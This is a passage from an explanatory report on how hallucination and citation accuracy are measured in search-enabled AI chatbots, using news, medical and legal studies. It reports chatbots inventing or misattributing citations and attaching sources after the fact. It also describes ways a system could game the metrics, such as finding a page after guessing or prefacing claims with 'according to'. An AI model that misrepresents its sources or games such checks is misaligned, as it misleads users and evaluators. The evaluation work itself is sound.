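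Zhan and colleagues treat the search engine as outside the agent and check claims only against the results it returned. If a blog post is wrong and the agent reports it faithfully, the claim passes. HALLUHARD has the same gap, because its grader checks whether the cited source supports the claim, not whether the source is reliable. Neither study measures how many false statements models with search pick up from poor or outdated pages. SimpleQA and the Stanford test can catch some of these, but neither separates them from other errors.

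### Does search solve hallucination?

Huang's claim is nearly right for short questions with one findable answer, if "hallucinate" means giving a false answer. It is wrong for long answers with citations, where the leading models of late 2025 still cited real sources for claims those sources didn't support. The Stanford results contradict it whichever definition is used, because that test covered both false statements and misused sources.

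The objection that the hardest tests demand unusual detail has some merit. HALLUHARD's prompts ask for a citation wherever an answer relies on a source. Its legal grader is instructed to fail a reference if the year or page number is wrong, and to fail the content if any part of the claim goes beyond the source. Few people ask a chatbot for such detailed citations. Zhan and colleagues selected tasks because agents failed them. On prompts that resemble everyday use, OpenAI reports far lower error rates, with about 1% of claims wrong when its recent models can browse, though OpenAI produced those figures itself.

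The objection shows that nobody should quote 30% as the error rate an ordinary user will meet, but it is a weaker explanation for the errors that remain after search. HALLUHARD's opening questions aren't especially obscure. One asks how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, another how a common statistical method deals with incomplete data, and a third whether a witness's testimony is admissible. The medical questions come from guidelines that anyone can download, yet with search Opus still failed on 29% of its medical claims and GPT-5.2 on 49%. Information on these subjects can be found, so most of the difficulty seems to be in making detailed claims that the source supports. A patient who asks about a drug and clicks on the cited link also depends on the model's ability to do this.

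Strict grading also affects error rates both with and without search. Without search, a model can state a true fact but misremember the reference, and HALLUHARD counts that as a hallucination. Part of the fall from 60% to 30% therefore reflects better references rather than fewer false statements, so the test may overstate how much search reduces false statements. Asking the same questions without requiring citations, and grading the claims only for truth, would help measure that reduction separately.

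Fan and colleagues think more computation, better retrieval and actually reading the documents can reduce errors in detailed cited answers. They consider obscure facts the harder problem because new ones keep appearing, which seems right for a model working from memory. With search, an obscure fact is a problem only if no page has it or the query misses the page, and SimpleQA results suggest that this is uncommon for short, precise questions.

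An evaluator can estimate how much of a system's error comes from search and how much from reading and composing by running the same questions three times: from memory, with search, and with a page known to contain the answer supplied in the prompt. Suppose the system gets 40% wrong from memory, 12% with search and 5% with the right page. Search has removed 28 points of error. Another 7 points come from searching badly or trusting the wrong page, and a better search engine might remove them. The last 5 points come from reading and composing, so reducing them would take a better model or a check on the finished answer. This division is approximate, because some of the 7 points may be reading errors caused by the other pages in the search results, which are absent from the third run.

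## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

A chatbot that has found the right page can still misread it or add to it, and citations give readers a way to catch those errors. Suppose a chatbot says that the last keeper left the lighthouse at Tarn Head in 1988 and cites the harbour authority's history. A tester can check five things, in this order:

1. Does the history exist?
2. Does the citation identify it correctly?
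3. Does the history support the whole claim?
4. Is it reliable and up to date?
5. Did the model use it to write the answer, or attach it afterwards?

Many citations fail before anyone can check whether they support a claim. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent a month asking seven chatbots for the day's five most important news events in Quebec, with a link to a specific article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that he collected 839 links. Of these, 239 were incomplete, 140 didn't work, and about 18% were invented or led to something other than a news site, such as a government page. The other 311 led to real articles, and the chatbot's summary was accurate for 142 of them.

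Those 142 links are 46% of the links that reached an article but only 17% of all links. Anyone who publishes a support rate therefore has to say whether it includes citations that failed an earlier check.

### Finding and identifying the source

To check that a source exists, the tester opens the link or looks up the title in a library catalogue, a court database or a register of published papers. Software can check thousands of links, but it can wrongly reject a real source because the page has moved or the site blocks automated visitors, and it can wrongly accept a link that leads only to a newspaper's homepage. Searching for the title elsewhere usually shows whether the source was invented or is just hard to reach.

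The tester then compares the title, author, publisher and date in the citation with those of the source. *HALLUHARD* combines these two checks under "reference failure", but keeping them separate gives more information. *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, has a separate category for links to a source that contains the information but isn't the one named. A patient could use such a link to verify the claim, even though a librarian would mark the reference wrong.

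The best-known test of identification comes from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In February 2025, its researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and asked eight AI search tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3.

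Grok 3 also gave links to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers, sometimes after it had identified the article correctly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. The rates are "share wrong", meaning wrong answers divided by all queries, so a tool could lower its rate by declining more often. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than their free equivalents and also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

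The Tow Center gave the tools a text and asked for its source, while most people ask a question and receive sources along with the answer, so the 60% is not the share of citations that are wrong in ordinary answers. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so for those articles the right response was often to decline. The researchers ran each query once and acknowledge that a second run would probably give different answers. The test shows that these tools often named a source confidently without having found it, but the test is 20 months old and the tools have changed.

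Several tools linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the originals. A copy supports a claim as well as the original, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit. Readers may not notice whose reporting they are reading even when the link is correct. In a Canadian audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), 52% of answers written with web search included a link to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

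### Citation recall and citation precision

A source can exist, carry the right title and still not contain the claim. To test for this, someone has to read the source and compare it with the statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, told their annotators to count a statement as fully supported if a typical listener would accept it with "according to the cited pages" in front. They then calculated two percentages:

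citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations

Their rules require support for nearly every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", but not for remarks such as an offer to say more. A statement with several citations passes if the sources together support it. A citation contributes if it supports the whole statement by itself. If no single citation does, a citation contributes when it supports part of the statement and the others supply the rest.

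Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated almost the same two measures in a benchmark called ALCE. It replaces the annotator with a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. A citation has a precision of zero if the sentence's citations together don't fully support it, or if the citation can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without that one.

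Here is a three-sentence answer with four citations, marked A to D.

> The lighthouse at Tarn Head opened in May 1934 and stands 31 metres high (A, B). The last keeper left in 1988, after engineers automated the light (C, D). The harbour authority runs tours every summer.

| Source | What it contains | Contributes support? |
|---|---|---|
| A, a newspaper report from 1934 | The opening date but not the height | Yes, together with B |
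| B, an engineer's survey | The height but not the opening date | Yes, together with A |
| C, the harbour authority's history | The year the keeper left and the reason | Yes |
| D, a travel blog | A description of the view | No |

The first two sentences are fully supported and the third has no citation, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the four citations contribute, so citation precision is 75%. Researchers often combine the two in a harmonic mean, which here is 71%.

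Now suppose the model leaves out B, an accurate citation. No citation now supports the height, so the first sentence is not fully supported and recall falls to 33%. A no longer counts either, because a citation that supports only part of a sentence counts only if the whole sentence is supported. Only C counts out of the three remaining citations, so precision also falls to 33%, less than half what it was.

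The drop is smaller if the tester grades claims instead of sentences. The answer contains five claims: the opening date, the height, the keeper's departure, the reason for it and the tours. Sources support four of the five (80%) with all four citations, and three (60%) without B. Liu, Zhang and Liang graded sentences and acknowledge that one sentence can contain several claims.

The rules for partial support can affect a score more than the choice of model does. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored GPT-3.5 under ALCE's rules and under the paper's own. Precision was 39.5% under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under the paper's, while recall was about 24% and 26%, respectively.

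### What the two measures miss

Subtracting citation recall from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate. The sentence about summer tours may be true, but it lowers recall because it has no citation. A cited source can also be wrong, so a sentence it fully supports may be false.

A system can score well on citations without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, which is why ALCE also scores whether the answer is correct and reads naturally. Liu, Zhang and Liang studied real products and found that engines with more accurate citations tended to give answers that people found less helpful, apparently because those engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. The correlation was −0.96, but it seems to be based on averages for only four engines.

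Those four engines were Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They answered 1,450 queries in early 2023, and 34 people judged the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These results are too old to apply to current products, but they are a useful reference point because people rather than software did the grading.

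ALCE's automatic grader agreed with people on about 85% of recall judgements and 78% of precision judgements. The correction described earlier for grader mistakes applies here too.

### Support in medical answers

SourceCheckup is an automated test of whether medical answers match their sources. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to seven models' answers to 800 questions, a total of 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

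In the 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 writes a question from a medical reference text. The model under test answers in two or three sentences and gives links for every medical fact. Software splits the answer into statements, downloads the linked pages, and has a grading model decide whether each page contains each statement. When GPT-4 was the grading model, its verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

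SourceCheckup measures the share of links that open a valid page, the share of statements that at least one source supports, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

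Those two figures for GPT-4o also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers, while other answers have none. If 30% of statements failed independently, 51% of two-statement answers and 83% of five-statement answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. Two or three sentences of medical facts usually contain more than two statements, so independent failures would probably affect more answers than the reported figure.

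SourceCheckup passes a statement if any source in the answer supports it on its own, even if the model attached that source to a different sentence. A claim that combines information from two sources can therefore fail SourceCheckup but pass under citation recall.

### Support in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study of AI assistants' news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion.

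| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. This is the closest figure to a hallucination rate, although it also includes outdated information and misquotation. The 45% figure isn't a hallucination rate because it also includes missing context and muddled opinion.

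The 31% for sourcing combines several of the five checks, covering sources that don't contain the claim, answers with no sources, and invented links. Gemini accounts for much of it, and the rate for the other three assistants is about 18%. Gemini gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited information to a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify.

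The wording of the questions may have contributed, because each began with an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The study suggests that Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The graders also had an interest in the result, because they worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU wants AI companies to give publishers more control. Their ratings could still be accurate, but they would be more convincing if an independent group re-rated a sample and got similar results.

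The citations in these examples fail in different ways. ChatGPT gave a Swiss broadcaster detailed figures on China's exports, many of which appeared in neither cited source. In an answer about the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine articles from a Belgian broadcaster but referred to only three. One of the nine was about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, call such decorative references "ceremonial citations". In Georgia, when Perplexity found nothing on a broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that "according to" the broadcaster he had not. A claim like that is hard to check because the source contains no relevant passage.

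The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round, which the BBC ran on its own content, to 37% in the later one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the October 2025 figures were still in use in July 2026.

A Polish research company, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, repeated the study and published its results in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports 60 queries each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the answers, 46% had a significant problem, 27% a serious sourcing problem and 19% a serious accuracy problem. These results look almost identical to those of the original study.

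The sourcing results match less closely than they appear to. The Polish figure of 27% appears to leave out Gemini, because it is the average of the table's rates for ChatGPT (38%) and Perplexity (17%), and the table lists only "no sources" for Gemini. The EBU and BBC rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity was about 20%. The Polish figure is based on only 120 answers and has a margin of error of about eight points, so the real difference could be small or fairly large.

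Shen, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports to six chatbots in February. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, many of the chatbots got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right but did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. A chatbot can't add an unsupported detail when it picks an option from a list, so this accuracy is compatible with the sourcing problems that journalists found in written answers.

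Combining several kinds of failure produces much higher failure rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failing answers failed only on bias or choice of sources.

### Whether the source is reliable and current

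The support check does not distinguish between a satirical column and a court judgment. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health information, therefore separates whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's intended use. A ten-year-old study of healthy adults might fully support a sentence about a drug dose and still be the wrong source for a pregnant patient.

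Testing whether cited sources are reliable and current requires rules written in advance. A tester might accept only the current edition of a guideline, reject retracted papers, and require an independent source for a company's claims about its own products. The tester then looks up each source's publisher and date, and checks whether anything has replaced it. Software can check dates and retractions fairly well, but judging authority usually takes someone who knows the subject.

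The journalists in the EBU and BBC study found many sources that such rules would exclude. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity treated a satirical column as evidence of why people dislike Tesla. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech website that the country's military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT gave it were Wikipedia pages. This is a fault only if the rules require original reporting.

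This check doesn't establish whether a claim is true, because a current page from a respected body can contain a misprint and an anonymous blog can be right. Whether a source is suitable also depends on the question. The Kremlin's website is a good source for the Russian government's position but a poor one for how Vladimir Putin has stayed in office so long.

### Whether the model used the source

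A citation can pass all four of these checks and still mislead readers about where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the source also helped cause the model to make it. (For summaries, "faithfulness" means only that the document supports the text.) Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a page that supports the answer. The citation is correct but not faithful, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*. The finished text looks the same either way, so a reader can't tell from it whether a correct citation is also faithful.

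A tester who controls the documents can check whether the model relied on one by changing it. In the Tarn Head case, the tester edits the harbour authority's history so that the last keeper leaves in 1986 instead of 1988, then asks the question again. If the model answers 1986, it relied on the document. If it still answers 1988 and cites the edited history, the answer came from somewhere else and the citation no longer supports it. If it answers 1988 and cites another page that gives that year, it may have used different evidence, so the tester should edit every document that contains the date.

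One run isn't enough, because answers vary between runs. Suppose the model answers 1988 in 19 of 20 runs with the original history and in 4 of 20 with the edited one. That drop of 75 percentage points is strong evidence that the document determined the answer. A drop from 19 to 18 suggests the document made little difference.

Removing the document is a simpler but less conclusive test. If the model then abstains or gives another year, its original answer probably depended on the document. If it still answers 1988, it may have memorized the date, but it may also have used the document the first time. Changing the date in the document distinguishes these possibilities better because it makes the document conflict with the model's memory. However, a model that detects the conflict may reject the false date even if it normally relies on the source. Small, plausible changes reduce this risk.

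Wallat and colleagues propose the editing test as a necessary condition for a faithful citation, but their experiment tests a different condition, that adding irrelevant documents shouldn't change what the model cites. They gave Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers, real users' questions and passages from Wikipedia. After the model answered, they added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a document unrelated to that citation and asked again. The added phrase doesn't make the document support the answer, so citing that document suggests that the model was matching words.

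The model repeated the earlier statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. The 57% applies to documents they had altered as bait, not to the model's ordinary citations. The model could also have taken its answer from the right document and cited the altered one as an extra. The experiment shows that this model often chose citations by matching words, and the researchers acknowledge that confirming the rest would require examining the model's internal states.

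Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. In one of ALCE's tests, ChatGPT answered from memory, and software then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. Citation recall and precision were both 26.7%, compared with 73.6% and 72.5% when the model had the passages while writing. The answers were almost as good, containing 38% of the expected facts compared with 40%, so wrong answers don't explain most of the missing support.

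Later work suggests that the timing of citations isn't the main problem. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a small model added its own citations to larger models' answers after the original citations had been removed. Its combined score for recall and precision was 59.8 on Llama 3.1 70B's answers, compared with 59.7 for the original citations, and 61.0 on another model's answers, compared with 62.3. The small model cited less but more precisely. The most likely explanation for the difference from ALCE is that these answers were based on documents, so there was something to cite.

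Citations added this way can be accurate, but they don't show how the model produced the answer. That matters to a hospital that updates its guidelines and expects its chatbot's answers to change with them. If the model answers from memory and finds a citation afterwards, it may keep recommending the old dose until someone notices that the new guideline gives a different one.

### Invented references in court filings and research papers

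The failures that attract the most attention occur at the first check. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Public lists of similar rulings now have many hundreds of entries. People have also found peer-reviewed research papers with references that match no publication.

These tallies show that invented references get past trained professionals, and that publicity about early cases didn't stop this. They can't show how often it happens, because they don't include the total number of documents written with AI. Suppose a list grows from 200 court cases one year to 600 the next, while the number of filings written with AI grows from 100,000 to 600,000. The rate has halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%, even though the count has tripled. Courts don't record which filings involved AI,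 so nobody knows the real total.

The count depends on how carefully people check citations. A case gets onto a list of rulings only if an opponent or judge notices the invented reference and the judge writes about it. If judges start checking every citation, the list will grow even if lawyers' behaviour stays the same. The unit of counting is also unclear, since a brief with one invented case and a brief with twenty may each count as one entry.

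In a laboratory test, researchers can check every reference a model produces and divide the number of hallucinated ones by the total. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* describes such a test, in which models without retrieval supplied references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. The resulting rate applies to references produced from memory with one particular prompt. The rate in published papers should be lower, because some authors use search tools or check their references, and many don't use a model at all.

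A tester could measure the rate in published research papers directly by drawing a random sample of papers from one year, checking every reference, and reporting both the share of references that don't exist and the share of papers with at least one such reference. A sample from before 2022 would show how many untraceable references people produced without chatbots. People would need to confirm any reference that software flags, because checking a long reference list creates many chances for a false alarm.

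## What counts as a failure when an answer cites its sources

Suppose a chatbot finds a leaflet that misprints the year the Tarn Head lighthouse opened as 1943 instead of 1934. The chatbot writes "The lighthouse opened in 1943" and links to the leaflet. The claim is false, but the leaflet supports it, and testers disagree about whether to count the answer as a failure.

The case for passing it, and for judging cited answers differently from answers given from memory, has four steps.

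1. A claim with a citation reports what a source says.
2. The reader can check that report by opening the source.
3. A faithful report of a mistaken source is therefore a different fault from an invention.
4. An unsupported claim is a fault even if it happens to be true.

The first step is true only of some wordings, and the second depends on readers doing something they rarely do. The last two steps are fairly sound.

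### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the first step into a formal standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement meets it under four conditions:

- The system supplies specific passages along with the statement.
- The meaning of the statement is clear in its context.
- Rewritten to stand alone, it is a declarative sentence that needs only a date to be understood.
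- An ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, accept the rewritten sentence with "according to" and the passages in front of it.

In one example, a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the system says "he was 25 years old", which is rewritten as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A passage supports this sentence if it gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, although the listener has to subtract to get his age. The date condition covers sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which become true only after enough time has passed.

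Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each answer in two stages. The judges first read the answer alone and decided whether they understood it, because people tend to use a source to fill gaps in a vague answer. They then compared the answer with the source. They failed the whole answer for a single unsupported detail, misleading wording, or missing context.

Judges assess attribution only for answers they can interpret, so the attribution rate excludes the rest. On a sample of 200 conversational questions, the judges could interpret 43% of one small model's answers and found 82.6% of those attributable. Only about 36% of all its answers were therefore both interpretable and attributable.

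Rashkin and colleagues deliberately test only whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. They leave the source's quality to a separate measure. The chatbot's answer of 1943 passes their test because "according to the leaflet, the lighthouse opened in 1943" is correct.

The objection to the first step is that chatbots usually leave out the "according to". "The lighthouse opened in 1943", followed by a link, states the date as fact. The citation adds a claim about the source, but the answer still makes the claim about the lighthouse. Defenders can reply that scholars write this way too, and that everyone understands a footnote as a report of someone else's work. But a historian who footnotes a wrong date has still got the date wrong, and a reviewer would say so.

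A chatbot that writes "a harbour leaflet gives 1943" claims only that the leaflet gives that date. It seems fair to grade that sentence only against the leaflet, but to grade a sentence that states the date as fact and cites the leaflet on whether the date is correct as well. The tester should count explicit attributions separately, however, or a developer could lower the error rate by putting "according to" in front of every claim.

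### Four standards for the same 200 claims

There are at least four ways to define a failure in a cited answer:

- Under a truth standard, a claim fails if it is false.
- Under a support standard, it fails if no cited source supports it, which includes claims with no citation.
- Under an invention standard, it fails only if it is both false and unsupported.
- Under a combined standard, it fails unless it is both true and supported.

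The table applies them to an invented set of 200 claims.

| Type of claim | Claims | Truth | Support | Invention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the source supports it | 150 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| True, but the cited source doesn't support it | 14 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| True, with no citation | 16 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| False, but the source supports it | 8 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
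| False, and the cited source doesn't support it | 9 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| False, with an invented source | 3 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Failures | | 20 (10%) | 42 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 50 (25%) |

The same answers have a failure rate of 6%, 10%, 21% or 25%. The four rates are linked, because adding the truth and support failures counts the 12 inventions twice:

combined rate = truth rate + support rate − invention rate

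Here that is 10% + 21% − 6% = 25%, so a tester who publishes any three of them has given readers the fourth.

Small rules within a standard also change the rate. Leaving out the 16 uncited claims lowers the support rate from 21% to 14% (26 of 184). The Stanford legal study's definition, "incorrect or misgrounded", resembles the combined standard but doesn't count true claims with no citation as failures, so it would give 17%.

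The choice of standard can also reverse the ranking of two systems. A second system might copy web pages closely but choose them badly. Of its 200 claims, 170 are true and supported, 24 are false but supported, 2 are true and uncited, and 4 are false and unsupported. Its support rate is 3%, its invention rate 2% and its combined rate 15%, all better than the first system's. Yet 14% of its claims are false, compared with 10% for the first system, so a company that chose it for its citations would give customers more false statements.

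Systems can also exploit each standard in a different way. A system can do well on truth by stating only what everyone knows, and on support by copying whatever it finds. The invention standard is the easiest to exploit, because a false claim doesn't count as invented if any page repeats it. A model could guess first and then search until it found a page with the same claim, so the invention rate shouldn't be the only measure.

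Measuring support also takes less work than measuring truth. A grader must research all 200 claims in this set to measure truth, but can measure support by comparing 184 claims with pages that the answer already links to. To find the inventions, the grader then needs to research only the 42 claims that failed.

### Is a faithful error a different fault?

The obvious objection to the third step is that the reader is equally misled either way. A village that plans the lighthouse's centenary for 2043 will miss it by nine years whether the model copied the date from a misprint or made it up.

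That is a good reason to count faithful errors, but they need different fixes from inventions. A faithful error repeats a mistake in a document. If someone corrects the leaflet, every system that reads the new version improves. An invention has no source document to correct, so the developer has to change the model or check its output. In the 200 claims, replacing the eight bad sources with good ones would lower the truth rate from 10% to 6% and leave the support rate at 21%. Adding good links to the 16 uncited claims would lower the support rate to 13% without changing the truth rate.

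A system that cites a satirical column as evidence can repeat its words exactly and still be unfaithful to it, because the column wasn't making a factual claim. Under Rashkin and colleagues' rule on missing context, the system's claim should also count as unsupported.

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, whether a faithful error counts as a hallucination depends on which source the tester has said takes precedence. In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia and says that the country lies above New York. The retrieved document says that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers "Freedstadt", which is a hallucination because the tester has stipulated that retrieved documents are correct. Under the same rule, a chatbot that repeated the misprinted leaflet would have made no error. If the tester instead lets real-world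 facts override the documents, the chatbot's answer of 1943 is a hallucination.

### True claims without support

The opposite objection to the fourth step is that it penalizes a system for giving a correct answer. A user who asks when the lighthouse opened and is correctly told May 1934 has no reason to mind that the linked page gives only its height.

But the user doesn't know that the date is true. In the invented set, 12 of the 42 unsupported claims are false (29%), compared with 8 of the 158 supported ones (5%). Real proportions will vary, but if unsupported claims are false more often, missing support is a useful warning even when the claim is true.

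True claims that are miscited should also be treated differently from those that are uncited. The 14 miscited claims give a false impression of their sources, and a student who repeats one with its reference will misattribute it to a real author. The 16 uncited claims don't misrepresent any source, but they leave the reader with more work. Some of them may not need a citation, since requiring one for every familiar fact encourages clutter. A tester who wants a single support rate should at least report how many of the unsupported claims simply lack a citation.

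### How often readers open the links

Establishing whether readers can check a citation is easy, but finding out whether they do requires evidence of their behaviour, and browsing records are the most direct source.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

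The 1% figure is approximate. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen different text, or no summary, in March. It also matched clicks with only the first three links in each summary, and most summaries cited at least three. On the other hand, it counted a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a summary click. These problems could change the figure somewhat, but are unlikely to raise it enough to show that people habitually check sources.

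The drop from 15% to 8% is harder to interpret because summaries appeared more often for long searches and for questions, and people may click less after those even without a summary.

Other studies give higher figures, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits with a click on a link in Google's summary | 1% |
| Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* | Searchers who clicked a citation in a usability study | 19% on phones, 7.4% on desktop computers |
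| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) | Use of references in ChatGPT, the highest of the chatbots studied | About 22% hovered over, 12% clicked |
| Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* | ChatGPT users in a British survey who say they click through to links | One in four |
| Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) | People in 27 markets who say they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources | 4% of everyone surveyed |

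The Reuters Institute's 4% is less comparable to Pew's 1% than it looks, because it is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that about 44% of those users, or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding, say they often open the sources.

People who say they habitually check the links may be exaggerating, as the Reuters Institute itself warns. They may also be right, since someone who considers checking a habit could still open very few of the links. The survey Reeves describes has another weakness, because Ipsos ran it for a publishers' trade body with an interest in showing that AI reduces visits to publishers' sites.

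People who open a cited link don't always do so to check a claim. The most common reason chatbot users give for clicking through is wanting more detail (51%), though they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot itself to assess how reliable a source is, so some of the checking relies on the same system that may have made the mistake.

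### What a check would catch

For the 200 claims, a reader who opened all 184 links and read carefully would find all 12 inventions. A reader who opened one link in ten at random would find about one, and most readers who opened one in a hundred would find none.

Even a reader who checks every linked page would miss the eight faithful errors, because each page contains the false claim. This badly weakens the argument that faithful errors are excusable because the reader can check the source. To catch the 1943 date, a reader has to compare the leaflet with another source.

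A citation still helps a little here because, unlike a bare "1943", it shows that the date comes from a leaflet, and a cautious reader may want to check another source.

Defenders of the second step can also argue that a few careful readers protect everyone else when all readers see the same text, as when someone corrects an encyclopedia. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a correction may not reach the next person unless the developer changes the system. Professionals are a better example, because a lawyer who must read every case before citing it will do the checking and find a link very useful.

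A more serious worry is that citations make people trust an answer whether or not the sources support it. The evidence is suggestive. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* found that users remained satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate, such as Qwen, and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier research in which summaries and other features of search pages influenced how credible people found the information.

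Satisfaction is different from trust, though, and products differ in speed and style as well as references. A proper test would show three groups the same answer, one with no citations, one with good citations and one with irrelevant citations, and ask people how much they believe it. If irrelevant citations raised belief as much as good ones, miscited claims would deserve a heavier penalty than uncited ones.

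### The dispute over closed-book tests

A closed-book answer has no citations, so truth is the only one of the four standards that can usefully apply to it. People who compare closed-book and cited answers should therefore use the truth standard for both. Comparing a truth rate for closed-book answers with a support rate for cited answers shows very little.

Some object to any use of closed-book tests for products that people use with search. A chatbot that looks up a date doesn't need to remember it, and its developer may have trained it to search whenever it is unsure, so a test with search turned off measures a product that nobody uses. The SimpleQA and HALLUHARD results partly support this objection, because search changed the models' error rates on both tests and their ranking on HALLUHARD.

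A model can't look up every statement in a long answer. It retrieves a few pages and supplies the rest from memory, including background, definitions and the links between facts. Even Zhan and colleagues' research agents, which do little except search, made some claims that none of their retrieved pages supported.

Suppose a report contains 40 claims. The model takes 32 from retrieved pages and gets 2% of them wrong, and it adds 8 from memory and gets 20% of those wrong. We would expect 0.64 errors from the pages and 1.6 from memory. The claims from memory are a fifth of the total but account for 71% of the expected errors, and better search won't reduce those errors unless the model uses it for those claims too.

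Both sides are right about different quantities. A closed-book hallucination rate is a poor predictor of the rate for a product with search, but a reasonable measure of one part of it, the errors in facts the model adds from memory. Even for those facts it is only a rough guide, because they are probably easier than test questions chosen for their difficulty. Closed-book tests matter most for software that calls a model without search, and for checking whether a model detects gaps in its knowledge that should trigger a search. Anyone choosing a search product should test it with search on and score every claim in the answer, including those without a link.

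### Who answers for a faithful error

The harbour authority printed the leaflet with the wrong date, the search system retrieved it, the model repeated the date, and a company published the answer. A tester can usually work out which of the four could have prevented the error by asking three questions in order.

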